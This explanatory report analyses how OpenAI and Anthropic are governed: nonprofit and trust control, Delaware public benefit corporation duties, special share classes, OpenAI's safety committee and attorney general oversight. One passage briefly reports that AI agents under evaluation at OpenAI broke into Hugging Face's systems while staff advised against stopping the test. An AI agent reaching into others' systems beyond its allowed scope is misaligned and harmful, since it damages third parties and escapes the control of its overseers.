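# Nonprofit Control, Public Benefit Corporations and Stock Market Listing in AI Companies

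## The legal forms involved and what a stock market listing adds

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two leading American developers of AI models. Both raise money from investors as for-profit companies, but a separate body with a public mission picks most or all of each company's directors, who have final authority over the business. At OpenAI Group, the company in which investors hold shares, that body is a charity called the OpenAI Foundation. At Anthropic, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Both companies are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit corporations whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests.

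Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described the company as about to become the most valuable public benefit corporation. OpenAI Group submitted a confidential draft for a listing in June 2026 but has since postponed it until at least 2027.

Public investors in these companies do not choose most of the directors, and the body that does choose them has a mission that may at some point cost the investors a great deal. People who buy stock usually expect the directors to work for their return, and expect to be able to vote them out. There is little precedent for this arrangement. The listed PBCs so far include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all far smaller than these AI companies. ABC News,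 in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), called applying the form to companies worth potentially trillions of dollars "uncharted territory".

### Nonprofit corporations and purpose trusts

A nonprofit corporation has a board and staff like any other corporation, but it has no owners. It can earn a surplus and hold shares in a profitable business, but the law restricts how it can use that money. According to an IRS technical guide, a charity exempt from federal tax under section 501(c)(3) may not let any of its net earnings benefit a private shareholder or individual. It may pay its staff but not distribute dividends.

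State law also irrevocably dedicates a charitable corporation's assets to charitable purposes, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*. A board that no longer wants to run a charity can dissolve the corporation, but the assets must then go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. Delaware law bars a nonprofit corporation from merging with a PBC. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In its October 2025 recapitalization, holders of interests in its for-profit arm exchanged them for shares in OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit remained a separate corporation that owns part of the business.

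A charity's directors owe their duties to its purpose, which cannot enforce them in court, so the state supervises charities. California's *Government Code section 12598*, on Public.Law, gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation that operates in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it, and OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with both offices before the recapitalization. This supervision is limited because the California Department of Justice counts some 135,000 registered charities at any given time, and attorneys general have many other duties.

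OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs) in the Delaware sense, which means they are for-profit companies. In California, the same term refers to an ordinary nonprofit charity.

Anthropic's controlling body is instead a purpose trust. In most trusts, trustees hold property under binding terms for the benefit of particular people, who can go to court if the trustees break those terms. A purpose trust has a purpose in place of those people. Delaware allows such trusts even when the purpose is not charitable, and provides for an "enforcer" because there is no beneficiary to hold the trustees to the terms. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, the trust's terms can name the enforcer, and the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, appoints one if nobody is left to serve. Unless the terms provide otherwise,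 a person with a particular interest in the purpose, beyond one that everyone shares, may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The terms may also give the enforcer the sole right to sue, known as exclusive standing, so a trust for the benefit of all humanity could have only one person entitled to hold its trustees to that purpose.

Attorneys general supervise charitable trusts much as they supervise charities, but they generally don't supervise noncharitable purpose trusts, so the written terms of those trusts matter more. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the company in early October, before its public filing. The trust agreement was not public then, so outsiders could not know who the enforcer was or what would end the trust.

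### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Delaware has offered the PBC form since 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of an online collection of legal casebooks. An existing company can adopt the form by amending its certificate of incorporation, or charter. Veeva did this in 2021, eight years after it went public as a conventional corporation.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than the stockholders as such. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to OpenAI's announcement *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI Group shares its parent charity's mission of ensuring that artificial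 general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

Section 365 then sets out the balancing duty. Directors must manage the company in a way that balances three things:

- the stockholders' pecuniary interests;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit in the charter.

The section does not weight or rank them. A director's decision satisfies the duty if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is very easy to meet. If a safety team advised delaying a new model by six months, a board that read the advice and thought hard about it would almost certainly satisfy the duty whether it delayed the model or released it anyway. The standard therefore gives profit-minded directors as much protection as it gives mission-minded directors facing angry investors.

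The intended beneficiaries of a public benefit corporation can do little about how its directors balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over the balance. Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director with a large shareholding can still claim the legal protection for disinterested decisions. OpenAI Group's charter departs from the default balancing rule only on safety and security issues, where it bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests.

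In daily business, a public benefit corporation (PBC) differs less from an ordinary corporation than its name suggests, because courts already give ordinary directors wide latitude to spend money on staff, communities or caution if they can connect it to the company's long-run value. The difference is greater when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, his price was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. The directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price.

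At least every two years, a PBC must also give its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and the board's assessment of the company's success. The law does not require the company to publish this statement or have an outsider check it, though its charter can require both. California has stricter rules for its own for-profit version, the "benefit corporation", which must measure its impact against a third party's standard and either post a yearly report online or supply it on request.

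People often confuse PBCs with "B Corps". A B Corp is a company that B Lab, a private nonprofit, has certified as meeting its standards for social and environmental performance. B Lab can withdraw the certification, but it cannot change a company's legal form. A Delaware charter may require certification by a third party, but a company can be a PBC without it.

Anthropic thought the public benefit corporation form too weak for its purposes. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the form legally allows directors to balance public interests against stockholder value but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders. This seems right, and it explains why both companies added something to the form. If almost any considered decision satisfies the duty to balance these interests, the outcome depends mostly on who the directors are, and therefore on who elects them.

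### Separating votes from economic rights

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote in electing its directors. A company's charter can create several classes of shares and divide these rights among them in almost any proportion.

A company worth $10 billion might have 100 million shares, each with an equal claim on profits. Investors could hold 99 million shares of a class that can't vote for directors, while a foundation holds the other 1 million, in a class that elects the whole board. The foundation would then choose every director with a stake worth $100 million, or 1% of the company.

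Now the board considers shelving a product that would add $1 billion to the company's value. Shelving it would cost the foundation $10 million and the investors $990 million, and the investors cannot replace the directors. If the controller holds a fraction *s* of the economic value, a decision that costs the company *C* costs the controller only *s* × *C*. A controller with a small stake therefore loses little by putting a mission first or by self-dealing. For example, a controller with a 1% stake who steered a bad contract to a friend's firm would bear only 1% of the damage. The ban on paying out a charity's profits, or a rule that trustees hold no stake, removes some of the temptation to misuse control, but neither gives the controller a reason to care about the investors' losses.

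OpenAI and Anthropic sit at different points on this scale. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and held 26% of its equity when the recapitalization closed, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in *Our structure*. A safety decision that cost the company $1 billion would cost the charity about $260 million that it could otherwise give away. OpenAI presents the stake as a way to align incentives, which it does, but the stake also gives the foundation a financial reason to hesitate over such decisions. Anthropic's trust has no such reason, because it elects a majority of the board through a single Class T share that carries no economic rights.

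Investors have bought shares with unequal voting rights before. Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the design with the share structures of Zuckerberg, Musk and the New York Times. Founders and families with this kind of control usually have a great deal of their own money in the company, which gives other shareholders some reassurance, but a trust with no stake can't reassure them in that way.

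### What changes with a listing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It can start by submitting a confidential draft, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done. This gave Anthropic the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company must publish the S-1 and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, when it pitches the shares to large investors. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October. Sales can start only when the registration statement takes effect. The company and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, then set a price, and trading opens on an exchange, Nasdaq in Anthropic's case. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected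 to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it.

The SEC reviews a company's disclosure but does not judge whether the investment is sound or the governance structure sensible. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the securities, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The process does require companies to be candid about who controls them and how. The same cover describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and points readers to a set of risk factors about it. Those warnings inform buyers and also protect the company, since an investor will struggle to sue over a risk that the prospectus spelled out.

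After the sale, the company continues to disclose information through audited annual accounts, quarterly results and prompt reports of major events. The exchange has its own rules, such as requiring a majority of independent directors, though a "controlled company" like Anthropic may skip some of them.

Listing also expands the group of people who can sue, from a limited number of investors, many with negotiated contracts, to a large and changing body of public stockholders. Under federal securities law, even a small buyer can bring a claim over a misleading statement that caused a loss, so a company's statements to the market about its mission and safety practices could give rise to such claims. It also becomes easier to sue over the balancing duty, because holders of a listed PBC need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For an ordinary corporation, Delaware sets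 no minimum holding for a derivative suit (one that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf), as H2O notes.

A listing also adds a daily share price. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, though Zinner points out that those trades were between investors and did not change what the company had raised. The price still affects management indirectly. Employees who hold stock watch it, and a low price makes the next share sale more expensive. At most companies, a low price also attracts hostile bidders and campaigns to replace the board, but that threat largely disappears when outside investors cannot elect a majority of the board. Before the listing, Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. If they do, the discount will be hard to separate from the other influences on an AI company's share price.

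The table below compares the two companies but simplifies two points. Delaware's attorney general described the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors as exclusive, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, but the advocacy group Not For Private Gain reads the power to remove them as shared in its *November update*. Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, according to the commentator Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

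| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors. A committee of its board can halt a model's release. | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of directors. The co-founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which covers the other seats. |
| Who profits | At the October 2025 closing: the Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, current and former employees and investors 47%. | Holders of Class A and Class N stock, on equal terms per share. The trust's share and the Class F share earn nothing. |
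| Who can enforce | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, over the charity and the terms of the recapitalization. Stockholders above the minimum holding, over the balancing duty. | Stockholders above the minimum holding, over the balancing duty. Public buyers and the SEC, over disclosure. Whoever has standing under the trust's terms, over the trustees. |

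## How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

The OpenAI Foundation is the new name of the nonprofit that OpenAI's founders set up in 2015. A registration form that OpenAI (2017) filed in California includes the nonprofit's Delaware certificate, dated 8 December 2015. The certificate is for a "non-stock corporation", which has no shares for anyone to buy. The board fills its own vacancies, so no outside group can elect a different board.

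In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit company to raise money for research and computing. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and the nonprofit had the right to everything above the caps. The nonprofit's directors controlled the company completely. Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that these directors appear to have had no duty except to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain traced the mission's priority to the company's operating agreement. The company's managers could therefore lawfully ignore the returns of investors who had put in billions of dollars.

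On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, resigned in protest. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly out of concern that Altman was commercializing products too hastily and not telling the board enough, though they allow that personal dislike may explain the dismissal.

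Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit company by their account, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand. It could not vote against the board, but within days it announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. When an executive told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 22 November the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Every director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

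The directors had full legal control of the company and had not lost a vote or a court case. But most of the company's value lay in its employees, who were free to resign, and a partner with plenty of money and computers was ready to hire them. If the directors had held out, they might have been left with a company of about 70 people.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Investors were pushing for a change, and SoftBank had made new funding conditional on the removal of profit caps. Press reports in January 2025 valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) estimates that this was roughly 9–19% of the company.

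A group led by Elon Musk then offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused, and Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI's executives were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help it fend off hostile bids and overrule other investors. The nonprofit's present powers can protect both the mission and the people already in charge, and this history makes it hard to say which of these purposes they exist to serve.

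In May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter to California's attorney general later that month, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. OpenAI still removed its profit caps, and the recapitalization took effect on 28 October 2025, when Delaware approved OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation.

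### Class N stock and the election of directors

Donovan reports in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 common shares and about 5.5 billion preferred shares. These are limits on how many shares the company may issue, and investors may hold far fewer. If someone buys the company, preferred stockholders usually get their money back before common stockholders. OpenAI nevertheless says that all its equity holders own the same type of traditional stock and share proportionally in any gains.

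The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N common stock. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) describes Class N as a single special share, which would explain why the number of authorized common shares ends in 1. The Foundation's 26% stake is separate and consists of ordinary shares.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. Fried and Reiter cite a provision of the certificate that gives the Foundation a majority of the vote for directors while it owns even one Class N share, and a majority is enough to fill every seat. Class B common stock seems to carry a vote for directors too, because the memorandum lets OpenAI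 Group issue it for acquisitions as an exception to a rule about new stock with that vote. Class B holders can presumably vote in the election but cannot change the result.

The Foundation shares the power to remove directors. Fried and Reiter read Article V of the certificate as also allowing the holders of two-thirds of the voting power outside the Foundation to remove up to one-third of the full board in any twelve months. This explains why the memorandum does not describe the Foundation's removal power as "sole". Transformer describes the power as exclusive, which does not match the certificate.

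Outside stockholders would find this removal power hard to use. They held 74% of the equity when the recapitalization closed, so two-thirds of their shares came to a little over 49% of the company. Microsoft alone held 27%, or about 36% of the outside shares, so it could block any removal if votes followed equity. Not For Private Gain seems to read the threshold as two-thirds of all shares, including the Foundation's, which would require support from about 90% of the outside shares.

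A successful vote would not achieve much either, because the Foundation picks the replacements. OpenAI Group started with seven directors, so outsiders could remove two in a year, and the Foundation could immediately fill both seats with people who share the removed directors' views. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power has "little bite". The power might still matter in an urgent dispute. If the board were split four to three, removing two of the four would change the majority until the Foundation filled the seats. Not For Private Gain objects that stockholders could use the power against directors they consider too focused on the mission.

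### Actions that need the Foundation's written approval

While the Foundation holds Class N, the California memorandum lists six things that OpenAI Group cannot do without its prior written approval:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend Article III of the certificate, which states the mission;
- agree to or complete a sale of its material assets or a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in startups' charters usually covers mergers and sales of the whole company;
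- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that votes on directors, apart from the exception for Class B;
- change the certificate or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

Most of these approval requirements stop OpenAI Group's directors from bypassing the Foundation. Without them, the directors could issue a new class of stock with more votes than Class N, or merge the company into another with a different charter. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) had found no amendments to the certificate and no public sign that OpenAI Group had taken any of the six actions without approval.

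The list leaves the ordinary running of the company to OpenAI Group's board. It gives the Foundation no veto over budgets, commercial contracts or the sale of ordinary shares that carry no vote on directors. A stock market listing would also need no approval under the list unless it involved new stock that votes on directors or a change that weakened Class N.

The Foundation also has no direct power to choose the chief executive. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors could dismiss Altman by a simple majority. Under bylaws from October 2025, dismissal requires the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce news site's summary of evidence from a law professor who testified for Musk. The original board had six nonemployee directors, so two-thirds meant four votes, the same as a simple majority.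 With eight nonemployee directors, it means six votes instead of five. The Foundation could still replace directors who refused to dismiss the chief executive, but that takes an extra step and a Foundation board willing to act against colleagues.

### The safety clause

Article III of the certificate commits OpenAI Group to the Foundation's mission and makes an exception to the directors' balancing duty. On "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", directors "must solely consider the Mission" and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of ...". Directors who follow this rule satisfy their fiduciary duties, and neither they nor the company's officers can be held liable for complying or helping others comply. Delaware's courts have given no guidance even on the ordinary balancing duty, so nobody knows how a judge would treat this exception.

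The phrase "any other interest" excludes more than profit. For example, a hospital that depends on a model has an interest in keeping access to it. Directors would weigh that interest separately under the ordinary balancing duty, but on a safety issue they may consider it only so far as it is relevant to whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

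The clause restricts the reasons the directors may act on but leaves the decision to them. For example, if tests of a new model gave ambiguous results while a competitor was about to launch something similar, protecting OpenAI's revenue would not be a permitted reason to release the model. The directors could release it because they believed a careful company should stay at the frontier, or because the model would speed up medical research. Both reasons fit the mission, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether they were the real ones.

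The clause's reach depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the certificate does not define the term. The California memorandum states only that it includes the decisions of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Fried and Reiter expect a wide reading, because many AI projects involve some safety question, and they conclude that directors will often be free or even obliged to ignore profit. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the reading will be narrow, and criticizes the clause for not explicitly covering other decisions in which money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI had not published its own interpretation by September 2026, and the directors are the first to apply one.

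### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Its powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024 and from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI has published neither, but the California memorandum describes what they should contain. The committee oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and has an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions in this area. It can also require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

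A contractual right does not depend on OpenAI Group's directors agreeing with the committee. But someone has to enforce the contract, and the two organizations that signed it share most of their directors. They could also agree to amend it, as long as they notify California's attorney general of material changes. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing.

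Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does real work, but weaker evidence that it could win a dispute, since by his account there had not been one, and the public does not know how long or how costly the delays were.

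Two months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it, and the company took a week to realize that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. It has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

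A power to halt releases would not have prevented this attack, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally. The approval right might have covered the decision to keep the tests running, depending on how the unpublished contract defines that right. But the committee can only object to what it knows about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee OpenAI Group. The Foundation could probably get that help, because the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to supply, free of charge, the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. The Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

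In September 2026, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined both the Foundation's board and the committee, as Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. The new director wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A board that wanted only automatic approval would probably not have chosen this person.

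### The Foundation's stake and what happens if it shrinks

The Foundation's stake has risen in value since the recapitalization. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, ranked the Foundation first among American charities on that basis. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion.

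A company that sells new shares reduces everyone else's percentage. Suppose that OpenAI Group has 900 shares, divided as they were when the recapitalization closed, and sells 100 new ones that carry no vote on directors, so that the new shares make up 10% of the enlarged total:

| Holder | Before the sale | After the sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 234 shares (26%) | 234 shares (23.4%) |
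| Microsoft | 243 shares (27%) | 243 shares (24.3%) |
| Employees and other investors | 423 shares (47%) | 423 shares (42.3%) |
| New investors | none | 100 shares (10%) |
| Directors the Foundation appoints | all | all |

The Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%, but its power to appoint directors would stay the same because Class N does not depend on the size of its stake. A safety decision that cost the company $1 billion would cost the Foundation $234 million instead of $260 million. The sale would affect Microsoft more. If the new shares could vote on removing directors, Microsoft's share of the outside vote would fall from about 36% to just under 32%, and it could no longer block a removal alone.

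The Foundation could even sell all its ordinary shares, a 26% stake, and still appoint the whole board, as Aguilar and Bracy point out, because the California memorandum ties its powers to Class N and sets no minimum for its economic stake. It would then have little money at stake in the company's success, much like Anthropic's trust. Selling everything quickly would probably depress the share price, but some sales seem likely in the long run because the Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI. Investors who are reassured by the Foundation's large stake therefore can't rely on the memorandum to preserve it.

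The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares increases the further the price exceeds that mark, but OpenAI has not published the formula. Starting from the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, a more than tenfold rise would make the company worth over $5 trillion, even if it issued no more shares.

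Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could lead the Foundation to prefer speed where the public would benefit from caution. The payoff supports this concern, because the warrant would be worthless after either a ninefold rise or a collapse. Through the warrant, the Foundation therefore gains from a very good outcome but loses nothing extra from a very bad one. The Foundation's ordinary shares probably matter more, since the warrant made up only about a sixth of its holdings at the end of 2025, assuming it accounts for all of the $26.8 billion in share rights. The ordinary shares also reward growth, but they lose value if the company does badly.

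### Overlapping boards and the dispute over nominal control

At the recapitalization, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The eighth, Kolter, attends that board's meetings as a nonvoting observer. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together. In July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the digital bank Nubank and the bank BNY, joined both boards. Both banks are prominent OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with a possible listing in 2027.

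The attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director who serves only on its board by late October 2026. OpenAI had not designated one as of Not For Private Gain's September report. The two states word the requirement differently. According to the summary in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation needs two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board, so a new director could fill the second place. The California memorandum requires the second to be a "current" director. Read literally, that means someone who was on the Foundation's board in October 2025 must give up their seat on OpenAI Group's board.

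Not For Private Gain argues that the overlap between the two boards could make the Foundation's control nominal. Most Foundation directors also serve on OpenAI Group's board. They must put the mission first in their Foundation role, but as OpenAI Group directors they must balance it against stockholders' returns on everything outside safety and security. If the original Foundation board had asked whether OpenAI Group's directors were neglecting the mission, seven of its eight members would have been judging their own work. One of the seven was Altman, the chief executive whom OpenAI Group's board supervises. The attorneys general require annual training on these duties, but training will not help much if the directors have come to identify with the business.

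Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same overlap. In their view the Foundation's directors hold their power more directly because they occupy OpenAI Group's board seats themselves. Investors cannot elect them, can remove only a few of them, and have little hope of winning a lawsuit over how they balance profit and mission. Fried and Reiter therefore see the structure of 2025 as very similar to that of 2019, and they worry that the directors will do too much, as they think the board did in 2023. (Fried disclosed having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.)

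Not For Private Gain describes the change since 2019 as a significant downgrade. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business, with no duty to weigh investors' returns. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialize AGI, but that exclusion has ended. The Foundation now has to exercise control through its power over appointments, a list of decisions that need its approval, and a committee.

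Both sides largely agree about what the documents allow, but they disagree about what these directors will do. The evidence on that is mixed. Kolter's two formal delays and the committee's new member suggest some independence. But Transformer reported that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, and the Foundation still had no chief executive by September 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role, but the description is still strange because the nonprofit's committee can stop a release.

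Class N would remain powerful even if the directors always sided with management. Not For Private Gain notes that it would then mainly strengthen the directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft, much as special shares let founders keep control of other technology companies. Investors would be unable to replace the board, and the public would benefit little.

If the directors opposed management, they would be in a stronger legal position than the 2023 board was. The safety clause protects them from liability on safety issues, and the attorneys general expect them to use their powers for the mission. But employees could still leave, and in 2023 about nine in ten were ready to do so within three days.

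## The Delaware and California attorneys general and their conditions

If the Foundation's directors did not use their powers, the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, would be best placed to make them act. Stockholders cannot enforce a charity's mission, and Elon Musk's lawsuit raised the question of how far other private parties can. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for commitments from OpenAI.

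### Where each office gets its power

Delaware's attorney general has power over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. Delaware News describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

California's attorney general has power over the nonprofit because it does business and holds assets in the state, and California's charity supervision law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do either. A petition to Bonta that the San Francisco Foundation published cites two cases on this power. *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967) holds that all the assets of a corporation organized for charity belong exclusively to charitable purposes. *People v. Orange County Charitable Services* (1999) authorizes and requires the attorney general to ensure that the assets go to those purposes.

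These two kinds of power can conflict. Under the "internal affairs doctrine", the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's relations with its own directors, which would favor Delaware. The petition argued that the doctrine did not apply. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) called this the doctrine's "purported inapplicability" and insisted that it was complying with the law. The California Attorney General's memorandum of October 2025 settles part of the argument. Under it, Delaware law governs the directors' duties, but OpenAI also agreed that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California", which would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that California has no authority to supervise those assets.

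Both offices supervise charities. A PBC is not a charity, so under charity law the offices oversee OpenAI Group through the Foundation. If OpenAI Group's directors cut spending on safety to meet a revenue target, only stockholders could sue them over the balancing duty, but an attorney general could ask why the Foundation had not removed them. Not For Private Gain interprets the powers the same way, and adds that the states could intervene if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Before 2025 the nonprofit managed the whole business, so the states could in principle question any decision. Under OpenAI's proposal of December 2024, they would have had almost no say over the business.

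### The review, October 2024 to October 2025

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that California's investigation had lasted a year and a half, so it would have begun in the spring of 2024.

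A spokesperson for Jennings said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* that state intervention at this level "does not happen often" and mostly concerns nonprofit hospitals. Delaware's fraud and consumer protection director, Owen Lefkon, took part in the talks with OpenAI, and the state hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis & Company to help.

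Jennings credits "engagement and prompting" by the two offices for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. That is plausible, since either office could have sued to stop the original plan. But OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and the coalition's petition, so outsiders can't tell how much the states influenced the decision.

The offices then negotiated the terms for several months. Jennings wanted to put the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and ensure it was treated fairly in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. The Class N rights and the safety clause came out of these talks. OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025, and the California memorandum is dated 27 October. Both states announced their decisions on 28 October.

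Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection", and California promised not to object while expressly reserving all its rights. Neither state certified that the deal was a good one. Aguilar and Bracy are right that Bonta's position was conditional, but they overstate it when they write that he "approved" the restructuring.

California also had an economic interest in keeping OpenAI in the state, which gave it some reason to go easy on the company. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs on jobs and tax revenue, and puts OpenAI's benefit to the state's economy at over a billion dollars a year. Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won, but the promise allows the company to leave if the boards' duties or the mission require it.

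### Notice, meetings and public reports

The California memorandum obliges the Foundation to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate;
- an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of Class N;
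- a move of either organization's headquarters out of California.

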